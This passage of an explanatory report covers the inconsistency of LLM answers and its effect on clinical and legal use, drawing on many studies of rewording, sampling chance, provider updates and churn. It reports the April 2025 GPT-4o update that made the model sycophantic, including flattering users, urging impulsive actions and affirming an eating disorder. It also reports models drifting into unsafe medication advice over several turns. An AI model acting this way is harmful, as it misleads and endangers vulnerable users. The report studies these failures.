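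Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. This overstates the models' sensitivity to wording. When asked "yes or no", three of the models gave the same judgment on all 138 claims. A model that answers "yes" regardless of the claim will contradict itself when "not" is added to the question, even though the new wording did not change its answer.

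GPT-4 did better, giving the same judgment under all nine wordings for 5 claims, under eight of them for 63 claims, and under seven for 57. Across all the models, four wordings produced 67% of the judgments that differed from the majority. Three of these wordings contained "not" or "disagree", which can confuse people too, and the fourth offered two lettered options. Even without those four, the judgments were unanimous for only 33% of the items.

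The mildest change was reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes". The first wording gave the minority judgment in 188 combinations and the second in 275, so the two must have disagreed in between 87 and 463 combinations (4% to 22%). Even the lower figure is a problem in a dispute, because a party can keep rewording the question until the model gives an answer that helps its case, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". They also cite a study by Choi, who wrote 2,000 paraphrases for each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity to wording.

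Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, apart from GPT-4. Their results are therefore good evidence against the claim that training on a huge amount of text is enough to make a model a reliable guide to ordinary meaning, but weak evidence about the assistants that lawyers use in 2026.

Flip rates for reworded questions also include answers that would have changed anyway. If 20% of answers change when the same question is repeated and 30% change after a rewording, the rewording accounts for only about ten percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this comparison in a test of 25 models that grade other text. Rewording the request reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can become more consistent when a question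 is repeated while becoming more sensitive to wording, so testing for one doesn't replace testing for the other.

### Chance

Suppose a model answers a question by recommending going to hospital in 80% of runs and staying at home in the other 20%. If two people ask that question, the chance that they get different advice is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The 2 is there because either person could be the one told to stay at home. In general, if the model gives its usual answer with probability $p$, the chance is $2p(1-p)$, as long as there are only two possible answers and the runs are independent.

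The chance that a tester notices the problem depends on how many times the tester asks:

| Runs that give the usual answer | Two users get different answers | 3 runs show a change | 10 runs show a change | 20 runs show a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4% | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

A study that asks each question twenty times will therefore find many more "unstable" questions than one that asks each question three times, even if the models are equally steady. The studies below ask each question between two and twenty times, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

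#### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The slight shifts in a model's scores that remain at a temperature of zero come largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but their floating-point arithmetic has the same problem.

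A model's scores come from very long sums, which the software may split differently depending on how many users' requests are in the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that a team at Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as the main reason output varies at temperature zero. Other researchers found that changing the type or number of graphics processors, or the number format, also changed models' answers and their accuracy.

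In some models, the output can also depend on other users' requests processed in the same batch. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and each expert may be limited in how many tokens it can process at once. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the other text in the batch can therefore affect which experts process a given token.

Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers sent thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds (the numbers that start the random draw), and the outputs diverged at only a small number of token positions. However, a difference at one position can reverse the meaning of a sentence if it adds or removes the word "not".

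The Thinking Machines team also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It works on fixed hardware, but it is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed identical output forced the whole batch through the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. The researchers suggest that this may be why people mostly use such software for debugging and verification. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines could choose to accept the slowdown. Hydari and Iqbal note that such an organisation can control some of these numerical conditions, whereas a customer of a commercial service usually can't, even with a fixed seed.

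#### The same legal question, many times

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model change the names and condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. Based on each text, they asked each of three models 20 times, at a temperature of zero, which party should win.

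Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users can't lower from 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers tried. These unstable questions range from a 19–1 split to a 10–10 split, and for GPT-4o and Gemini a disproportionate number were close to 19–1. At 14–6, one of the researchers' examples, two litigants asking the same question would get opposite answers 42% of the time.

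Appeals that divide the judges are among the hardest legal questions, and the models agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, close to the rate of a coin toss. Answers to routine questions, such as the length of a deadline, should vary less, but this study doesn't measure how much less. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though this was more than the 11 or 12 expected if the instabilities were unrelated. That overlap is too small to support a general list of questions to keep away from AI.

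A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. A lawyer who saw only one answer could not tell from checking it, however carefully, that another run would have supported the other side.

A newer paper, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 contract questions, asking each one three times in several set-ups. The repeated answers disagreed in 6 of 90 comparisons in one set-up and 9 of 90 in another. Requesting the output differently changed 7 and 5 of 90 answers, so those changes may have been only the usual variation. The model gave the same answer all twelve times to 25 of the questions, but four of those answers were wrong. Repeating a question can therefore show that a correct answer was lucky, but it doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

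Open-ended tasks leave more room for variation than a choice between two answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), researchers ran one model twice to list the legal issues in a set of judgments. Sixty-three issues appeared on both lists. The overlap score was 78.3%, which implies that about 35 other issues appeared on only one list. A lawyer who ran the tool once would have no sign that any issues were missing.

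#### The same clinical question, many times

Several clinical tests use models released since autumn 2025. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 fifty telephone-triage notes and asked it to assign each one of five urgency levels. They repeated this ten times. The level changed at least once for 10 of the 50 notes. Their figures imply that about 27% of the runs for those ten notes differed from the most common answer, which is fairly close to the 80–20 example. For another 12 notes, the model gave the same wrong level every time.

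GPT-5.2 was less consistent when it could search the web, with changes on 26% of the notes, perhaps because the searches returned different pages. Pasting the relevant nursing guideline into the prompt cut this to 12%. The researchers' own system cut it to 6% by having the model answer the guideline's questions one at a time and using a fixed rule to turn the answers into a level of urgency. Most of the researchers are affiliated with Vstorm, a company developing the system, and the test notes came from the publisher of the guidelines. The system was at least 95% accurate on the publisher's notes but only 41% and 58% accurate on two outside sets of cases. Janiszewski and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to missing detail in the outside cases.

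Answers changed more often when models recommended cancer treatment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers asked each of four models four times to recommend treatment for each of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, the later answers differed from the first for 12.8% of patients with Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% with GPT-5.2, 28.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% with GPT-4o. Although Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent, it matched the hospital specialists' decision for 72 patients, compared with 78 for GPT-4o. The six-patient gap is too small to rank the two models, but Gemini's consistency didn't make it more accurate.

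*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested models on kidney disease, running each query three times at a temperature of zero. All three answers agreed in 89% of cases for Grok but only 60% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers suspect that R1's long written reasoning gives a small early difference more chance to change the final answer, but they didn't test this.

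Results for older models vary even more widely. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, cites one study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, and another on head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, researchers asked each model five times about four hospital decisions with no agreed right answer. The models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. The task probably matters as much as the model, because a case with one clear answer lies further from the boundary between answers.

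An average score can hide this variation. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs of the same model had similar overall scores on 408 yes-or-no labels, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 of the labels (95.1% to 96.6% agreement).

Doctors' judgments also vary, sometimes more than those of models. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the typical spread of the models' ratings was between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, compared with between 0.77 and 1.39 among physicians. Inconsistency alone doesn't make a model worse than a doctor, but people's expectations differ. Most patients know that a second doctor may disagree with the first, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme think that most lawyers and judges who use these tools assume that the same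 input always gives the same output.

### Earlier conversation

A model can give the earlier messages in a chat too little weight or too much, and there is evidence of both.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether models keep withholding unsafe medication guidance as a conversation continues. They ran 500 simulated conversations, each with three user messages, on each of eight models. Most of the models were current in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe, and the rate ranged from 24.4% to 96.2% by model. A test that stopped after the first reply would have found unsafe guidance in only 26.4% of conversations.

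In about a fifth of the conversations where the second reply was unsafe, the third was safe again. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of two physicians on 94.3% of the replies in a sample of 400 conversations. Jamil and Schmitt switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could and added no system prompt, so the rates may differ in the apps patients use.

The user asks for something slightly different each time, so the results don't show that a longer conversation by itself makes a model's answers worse. Some of the later questions might be harmless from a person who had said nothing else, but answering them is unsafe because of the plan the user has already described. In those cases, the model has probably given too little weight to the start of the conversation.

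Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found the opposite fault. They used the records of intensive-care patients and asked models to estimate each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current medical data the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate supplied with it. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second group of patients, where the models estimated the need for drugs to support blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points. If a ward acts on any risk above 50%, a shift of that size could alter the treatment of a patient whose condition hasn't changed.

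Taking an earlier estimate into account can be reasonable. A doctor who learns that a trusted colleague put the risk at 90% should probably raise their own figure. But the number in this experiment was arbitrary and contained no information about the patient. Zeng and Zhang also showed the model its own actual earlier estimates, which increased the error in 46.2% of later assessments and reduced it in 30.3%. Instructions to look at the new evidence first, or not to rely on the old figure, didn't solve the problem.

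The model's estimates also changed more after bad news than after good news. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised the estimate by 45.2 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6. This was partly because most estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained after the researchers allowed for that.

This October 2026 study mainly tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was barely better than guessing even without an earlier estimate. The seven other models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, also became less accurate on average when they saw their own earlier estimates. The 26.2 points can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but the risk is still worth testing for in any record system that stores a model's assessment and later puts it back into the model's input.

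The opening of a consultation can similarly influence a model's later judgments. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested how models judged urgency at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models' performance didn't improve with the evidence that came out after the patient's opening complaint.

#### Evidence from real conversations

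In March 2026, Stanford researchers released a corpus of chat logs called "Delusional Spirals". Johnson and Huo reanalysed 207,443 chatbot replies from it, in 3,278 conversations, to find out what came before a harmful reply. They report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 4.7 means the odds are multiplied by 4.7, so a 10% chance of a harmful reply (odds of 1 to 9) would become about 34%.

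In this data, the content of the earlier conversation, from both people and chatbots, predicted harmful replies better than its length did. The share of earlier content that was harmful had an odds ratio of 4.7 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.4), and a harmful message from the user immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.04 and a confidence interval that included 1.

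Johnson and Huo say this confirms a conversational version of their tipping formula, which they had published eleven months before the corpus appeared. They argue that the order of the three odds ratios rules out rival explanations, such as models getting worse in long chats or responding mainly to the latest message. The order is weaker evidence than they claim, because a share, a yes-or-no event and a length are on different scales, so the size of each odds ratio depends partly on the choice of units.

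The conversations came from only 19 people, all of whom reported psychological harm, and there was no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Someone with a fixed delusion may also keep returning to it, which would produce harmful replies early and late in a conversation without the early ones causing the late ones. The finding about length has the same limits. It doesn't establish that a long chat about a drug regimen or a lawsuit is safe, since those conversations can go wrong in ways unrelated to delusions, such as when the model loses track of a date.

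To isolate a cause, researchers would have to edit the conversations. They could replace the harmful replies in a logged chat with harmless ones, leave the user's messages unchanged, and have the model write the next reply many times from both the original and the edited chat. If the earlier harmful replies were the cause, the model should respond harmfully less often to the edited chat.

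## Changes made by the provider

The provider can change the service, so a user who types the same question into the same page may get an answer from a different system. Wording, chance and earlier messages can also change an answer, even when the service stays the same.

### What a provider can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it. Changes to the model include further training and quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model is cheaper to run. Changes to the system include those to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, and how much computing the service allows for each answer. A provider's chatbot can also differ from the version offered to businesses, or switch to another model mid-chat.

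Here is what a hospital or law firm might notice in each case:

| What changes | What the customer might see |
|---|---|
| Weights, through further training | Different advice, tone or caution on many topics at once |
| Quantization | Mostly the same answers, with some close decisions reversed |
| System prompt | Answers to all questions become shorter, warmer or more cautious |
| Safety classifier | A poisons unit's routine question about a lethal dose now gets a refusal |
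| Retrieval | The answer relies on a different guideline or judgment |
| Routing | Some requests get weaker answers than others |
| Target of an alias | Any change that a new model can bring, under the old name |
| Retirement of a model | An error message, or answers from a replacement |

Different changes can produce the same signs. If a legal tool stops stating filing deadlines, the cause could be new weights, a more cautious system prompt or a classifier that blocks the answer, but the customer sees only the text. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they can't tell from outside a closed service whether a change in behaviour comes from the model or from the system around it.

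Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. A sixteen-bit number can take 65,536 different values, but a four-bit number can take only 16. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, so it should matter most where two answers nearly tie, as in the earlier example of a 52% "yes" and a 48% "no". A hospital could therefore test the model on a hundred easy questions after such a change and see no difference.

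The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so other companies can offer it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI runs it in a four-bit format and says so, while Groq doesn't disclose its format. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't have. A hospital that tested its questions on OpenAI's service and then gave patients access through Azure would have tested the system without that filter.

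The model behind an alias can change many times. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek published these changes, but a law firm that didn't read the notes could not have learned of them from the model's name.

When a provider retires a model, the customer may get an error message or a replacement. According to its release notes, Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. This keeps the customer's software running but makes the change easier to miss than an error would be. Retirement dates also differ between companies. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Two clinics using the model through different services could therefore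 have had to replace it almost five months apart.

People who use a chatbot directly have the least information. None of the seven chatbot providers in Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard disclosed which dated snapshot was answering at a given time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

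#### How the update changed the model

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It makes these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

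The weight given to each signal affects which answer gets the higher total score. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer's total is higher, at 0.76 to 0.54, if the main signal counts for 90% of the total, but the flattering answer's is higher, at 0.70 to 0.60, if the two signals count equally.

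For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't check it.

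#### Why the checks missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

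One weakness of the user trial was that people may well give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them too much. A clinic that judged a new version by patient satisfaction would have the same problem. OpenAI's safety tests didn't detect the change either, even though they included questions about suicide and health.

#### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. This didn't require new weights, so it quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

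On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that free users had the old version back but paying users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Someone who repeatedly asked ChatGPT the same question could have used the old model on Wednesday, the new model on Saturday, the new model with a different system prompt early on Monday, and the old model again the following Wednesday.

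About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes this example to Bloomberg. A single reply doesn't show how often ChatGPT responded this way, or whether the previous version would have refused.

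OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes didn't contain enough information. It promised to announce even subtle updates, and to treat problems with reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. The full release was in place for about two days before OpenAI's first correction, so a clinic that relied on the chatbot but tested it only on the first of each month would have missed the problem.

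### Churn: how many answers change

Providers usually describe a new version by its total score on a test. Churn measures something different: the share of identical inputs for which two versions give different outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, express it as a probability. In simpler notation:

$$D = P\big(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request picked at random from those the service receives, and $g_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $g_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the outcomes the old and new versions give for it. To estimate $D$, a hospital would send the same requests to both versions and divide the number of changed outcomes by the number of requests.

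If an old and a new version are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases, both score 90%, but up to 200 cases can change between right and wrong. No case changes if both versions fail on the same 100 cases. If they fail on entirely different cases, the new version fixes 100 errors and introduces 100 others, so 200 cases change. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly one version is right on a case is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so about 180 cases change. The number should usually be lower for real versions, which probably share many errors because some questions are hard for both.

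The same reasoning applies to unequal scores. The number of cases that change between right and wrong is at least the difference between the two error counts and at most their sum. A rise from 900 to 920 correct answers out of 1,000, for example, could involve as few as 20 changed cases or as many as 180.

The total understates how much the newly introduced errors matter to a hospital. Staff may have learned that the old version was reliable on children's doses, for example, and begun to check those answers less carefully. If the new errors are in those answers, the staff's experience with the old version now makes the tool more dangerous.

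The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Abbas and colleagues use outcomes such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. If the time limit given for an appeal changed from thirty days to fourteen, that wouldn't count as a change in outcome, because both versions answered. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend scoring correctness as well. For legal work, it would make sense to treat the time limit itself as the outcome.

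Churn doesn't show that a version is worse, since some changed answers may be corrections. It also includes chance variation, as do the flip rates for reworded questions, so a fair test needs at least two runs of the same version for comparison. Most of the studies below don't report that comparison.

### The same medical questions, months apart

In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on three dates with the same 321 recorded calls from a heart-disease trial in China. The model used a transcript of each call to determine whether the speaker was the patient, and whether the patient had died, been admitted to hospital, had surgery or taken medication. The researchers compared its answers with those of trained staff who had listened to the calls.

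| Date | Agreement with staff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" cases that the model identified, and specificity is the share of true "no" cases that it identified. Between the first and last dates, agreement fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the share of "yes" cases that the model missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while the share of "no" cases that it marked "yes" fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. A trial team that checked only agreement would have seen almost no change, although the model had become more likely to overlook a hospital stay and less likely to report one that never happened.

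Chance variation should mostly average out over hundreds of recordings, so it probably doesn't explain why specificity fell to 80.8% and then rose to 97.5%. Shi and colleagues don't identify what OpenAI changed. They also present their own model as steadier than GPT-4, but they compare one set of its results with three sets from GPT-4. This shows that their model scored higher in overall agreement, but not that its results would stay the same over time.

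#### Gains that include losses

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4's answers from June 2023 and December 2024 to the same 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing examination. With the answer options shown, the model got 168 right in 2023 and 179 in 2024.

The paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed, but its significance test makes it possible to work this out. A net gain of 11 correct answers with a p-value of 0.027 fits 16 answers that went from wrong to right and 5 that went from right to wrong. Correctness therefore changed on 21 questions, or 11% of the total, while accuracy rose by less than six percentage points.

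The results by subject suggest that the five correct answers the model lost were all among the 75 questions on core knowledge and patient management. The figures for diagnosis, investigation and pharmacology are consistent with the model only gaining correct answers. Its score on the 75 questions rose from 65 to 67, which would mean it gained seven correct answers there and lost five.

Without the answer options, the score rose from 130 to 156. Baskaran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for this improvement, which must be a mistake. A rise of this size from 130 would give a p-value of about 0.01 or less, however the individual answers changed.

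The questions were publicly available and the chatbot could search the web, so it may have improved partly because it found the answers online or had seen them in training. Baskaran and colleagues asked each question once per round in each format. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of a change by OpenAI from chance.

#### A short interval as a comparison

Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, asked ChatGPT-4 the same 51 multiple-choice questions about bowel disease on the first day, day 15 and day 180. It answered 46, 47 and 43 of them correctly.

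Between day 15 and day 180, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Almost 20% of the answers therefore switched between right and wrong, although the score fell by less than 8 percentage points. The fall is weak evidence of decline, because a split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen about a third of the time if each of the ten changes had been equally likely to go either way. Over the whole study, the same chatbot's score on 51 true-or-false questions rose from 47 to 50.

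The first fifteen days give a rough idea of how much of this was chance. Five or six of the multiple-choice answers changed in that period (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent). If OpenAI made no relevant update in those two weeks, about half of the later changes might have happened without one. Nobody outside the company can be sure whether it did, so two runs on the same day would be a better comparison.

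#### Questions without one agreed answer

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers three chatbots gave in April 2024 with those they gave eleven months later, on the same 12 cases of suspicious thyroid lumps or lower-risk thyroid cancer. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four.

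Some of these changes would have mattered greatly to a patient, since the options included monitoring a small cancer, removing half the thyroid or removing all of it. But the researchers deliberately chose cases in which doctors disagree, and guidelines supported two options equally in five of the twelve cases.

Chance alone could explain the result for ChatGPT. With the 80–20 split described earlier, two runs differ 32% of the time, so almost four of twelve answers would change on average without any update. Seven or more would change only about once in twenty attempts. The evidence for a real change is therefore stronger for Gemini, and Google had replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro with 2.5 Pro between the two tests.

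Gemini's answers matched the guidelines in five cases at first and six later. Of its seven changes, three moved towards the guidelines, two moved away, and two were from one option outside the guidelines to another. For ChatGPT and Copilot, Effraimidis and colleagues report three moves towards the guidelines and two away, but also a rise from eight matching answers to ten. These figures conflict, since three gains and two losses would be a net gain of one.

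#### Legal questions

All of these repeated measurements concern medicine, and their churn figures may not apply to legal research or drafting. The 500 federal appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used would be a good starting point for a legal version. They asked each model about every case twenty times, so their data already contain an estimate of chance variation. Researchers could put the same cases to later models and look for any where a 19–1 split in favour of one party had become, say, 5–15. For most law firms, testing routine questions about deadlines and court rules would be more useful, because a changed answer is easier to recognise as an error.

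### Whether newer versions do better

Newer models have usually scored higher on medical examinations, so a hospital that refused every new version would have missed large improvements. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) cites work by Bicknell and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% on US licensing questions, GPT-4 scored 81.1% and GPT-4o scored 90.4%. It also cites a review of 45 studies by Liu and colleagues, which put GPT-3.5 at 58% and GPT-4 at 81%, and an Iranian specialist examination on which ChatGPT-4o scored 68.9% and ChatGPT-5 scored 74.5%.

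Wang and colleagues' own results were much steadier. They tested the models on 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing examination, the older models in March 2025 and the newer ones in February 2026. DeepSeek's score went from 552 with R1 to 546 with V3.2, and ChatGPT's went from 523 with 4o to 536 with 5.2. Neither change was statistically significant.

Despite these stable scores, many answers could have changed between right and wrong. DeepSeek's two models made 48 and 54 errors, so between 6 and 102 answers could have changed. For ChatGPT, with 77 and 64 errors, the range is 13 to 141. Wang and colleagues compare only the totals. Two senior clinicians judged that roughly 60% to 65% of each model's errors could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment, so the newer models' errors were about as likely to be serious as the older models'.

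A higher total can also hide a decline in the subjects that matter most to a particular user. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, tested two releases of an Anthropic model that were both called Claude 3.5, one from July and one from October. The overall score rose from 69.7% to 75.2%. Converting their percentages into numbers of correct answers shows where the improvement came from:

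| Test | Questions | July release | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated research questions | 1,000 | 331 | 503 |
| Swedish doctors' examination | 535 | 448 | 460 |
| Emergency medicine | 464 | 439 | 421 |
| General medicine | 666 | 639 | 620 |
| Total | 2,665 | 1,857 | 2,004 |

The October release got 147 more answers right overall. It gained 172 on the translated research questions, the test that Moëll and colleagues consider their least reliable. A disproportionate number of the correct answers on that test are "yes", so a model can score well by tending to say yes. On the other three tests combined, the newer release got 25 fewer answers right. An emergency department that chose it for its higher total would have got the release that did worse in emergency medicine, with 90.7% compared with 94.6%.

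Part of that decline may be due to formatting. The marking software rejected any answer that didn't exactly match the required format, even if the model had chosen the right option. A formatting error wouldn't matter much to a doctor reading the answer, but it could matter to a hospital whose software expected a particular format.

In the best-known early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% with the March 2023 snapshot to 51% with the June one (recounted in Zhang, 2026, *Same Name, Moving Target*). Critics objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model might, for example, stop writing out its working or give a different default answer when unsure, but still be able to do the task if asked in another way.

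That objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether models are getting less capable. It is less reassuring to a hospital whose software sends the same prompt every day, because the answers get worse in either case. A new prompt may restore the old results if the model's behaviour has changed, but if the model has lost the ability, the hospital needs a different one.

The 2023 result is old and doesn't show how much current models change. But the name "GPT-4" still causes problems in the medical literature. Zhang points out that the name covered several snapshots with materially different behaviour, but that a recent review of mental-health studies by Leung and colleagues combined results under it. The combined accuracy may not describe any single system that a clinic could use. If a study doesn't give the version, its publication date can still rule some out. For example, a paper published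 in September 2023 can't have tested the snapshot that OpenAI released that November.

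## How a change can harm patients, and what health rules require

A changed answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it before anyone notices that it is wrong. The number of people injured on a given day after an update is roughly:

$$H = N \times e \times m \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers that day that affect someone's care, $e$ is the share of those answers that the update turned from safe to unsafe, $m$ is the share of those errors that nobody catches in time, and $h$ is the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient. An update can also correct unsafe answers, and a full estimate would subtract the injuries this prevents.

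Suppose that 20,000 people with emergencies consult a public chatbot each day, and an update changes "go to hospital now" to "wait until tomorrow" for 2% of them, or 400 people. If 70% of them wait, and waiting injures one in ten of those who do, the update injures 28 people a day. Now suppose that a hospital's own tool answers 200 such questions a day, an update causes the same error in 2% of its answers, and doctors miss half of the errors. If waiting again injures one in ten, the update injures one patient every five days. These figures are invented, but they show why the two cases need different checks. The chatbot's update injures more people in two days than the hospital tool's does in nine months, but one extra injury every five days is much harder to distinguish from chance.

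### Three routes from a changed answer to an injury

| Use | Who could notice | How soon | How many people one change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks whether to seek care | The patient or someone at home | Often only when the symptoms get worse | Everyone whom the provider has moved to the new version |
| A clinician uses decision support | The clinician, a pharmacist or a colleague | At once if the advice looks odd, otherwise when a test or the patient's condition contradicts it | Patients at every hospital that uses the product, or at one hospital if only its own documents or prompt changed |
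| A tool drafts notes or messages | The clinician who signs, the patient, or the next clinician | Before signing, or months later | Everyone whose notes or messages the tool has drafted since the change |

A patient at home usually sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. If a chatbot tells someone with a tight chest to wait until morning, nobody with medical training reads the exchange. Even if the patient later reaches a hospital, the doctors may not ask about the chatbot, so the company that provides it may never learn of the error. A single change can affect a very large number of users, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

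Clinicians have a better chance of spotting an error because they know medicine and can examine the patient. But if an update makes a trusted tool miss a drug interaction, the doctor may not check for one, and the pharmacist may be the first to notice.

Errors in notes can stay hidden longest. Suppose a drafting tool has always copied penicillin allergies from old records into discharge summaries, but sometimes omits them after an update. The doctor who signs a summary has to notice that the allergy is missing, which is harder than spotting a false statement. The harm may come six months later, when another doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin. A drafted message to a patient carries a different risk, because it arrives under the doctor's name and the patient has good reason to trust it.

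### The Oxford trial of patients using chatbots

In the trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

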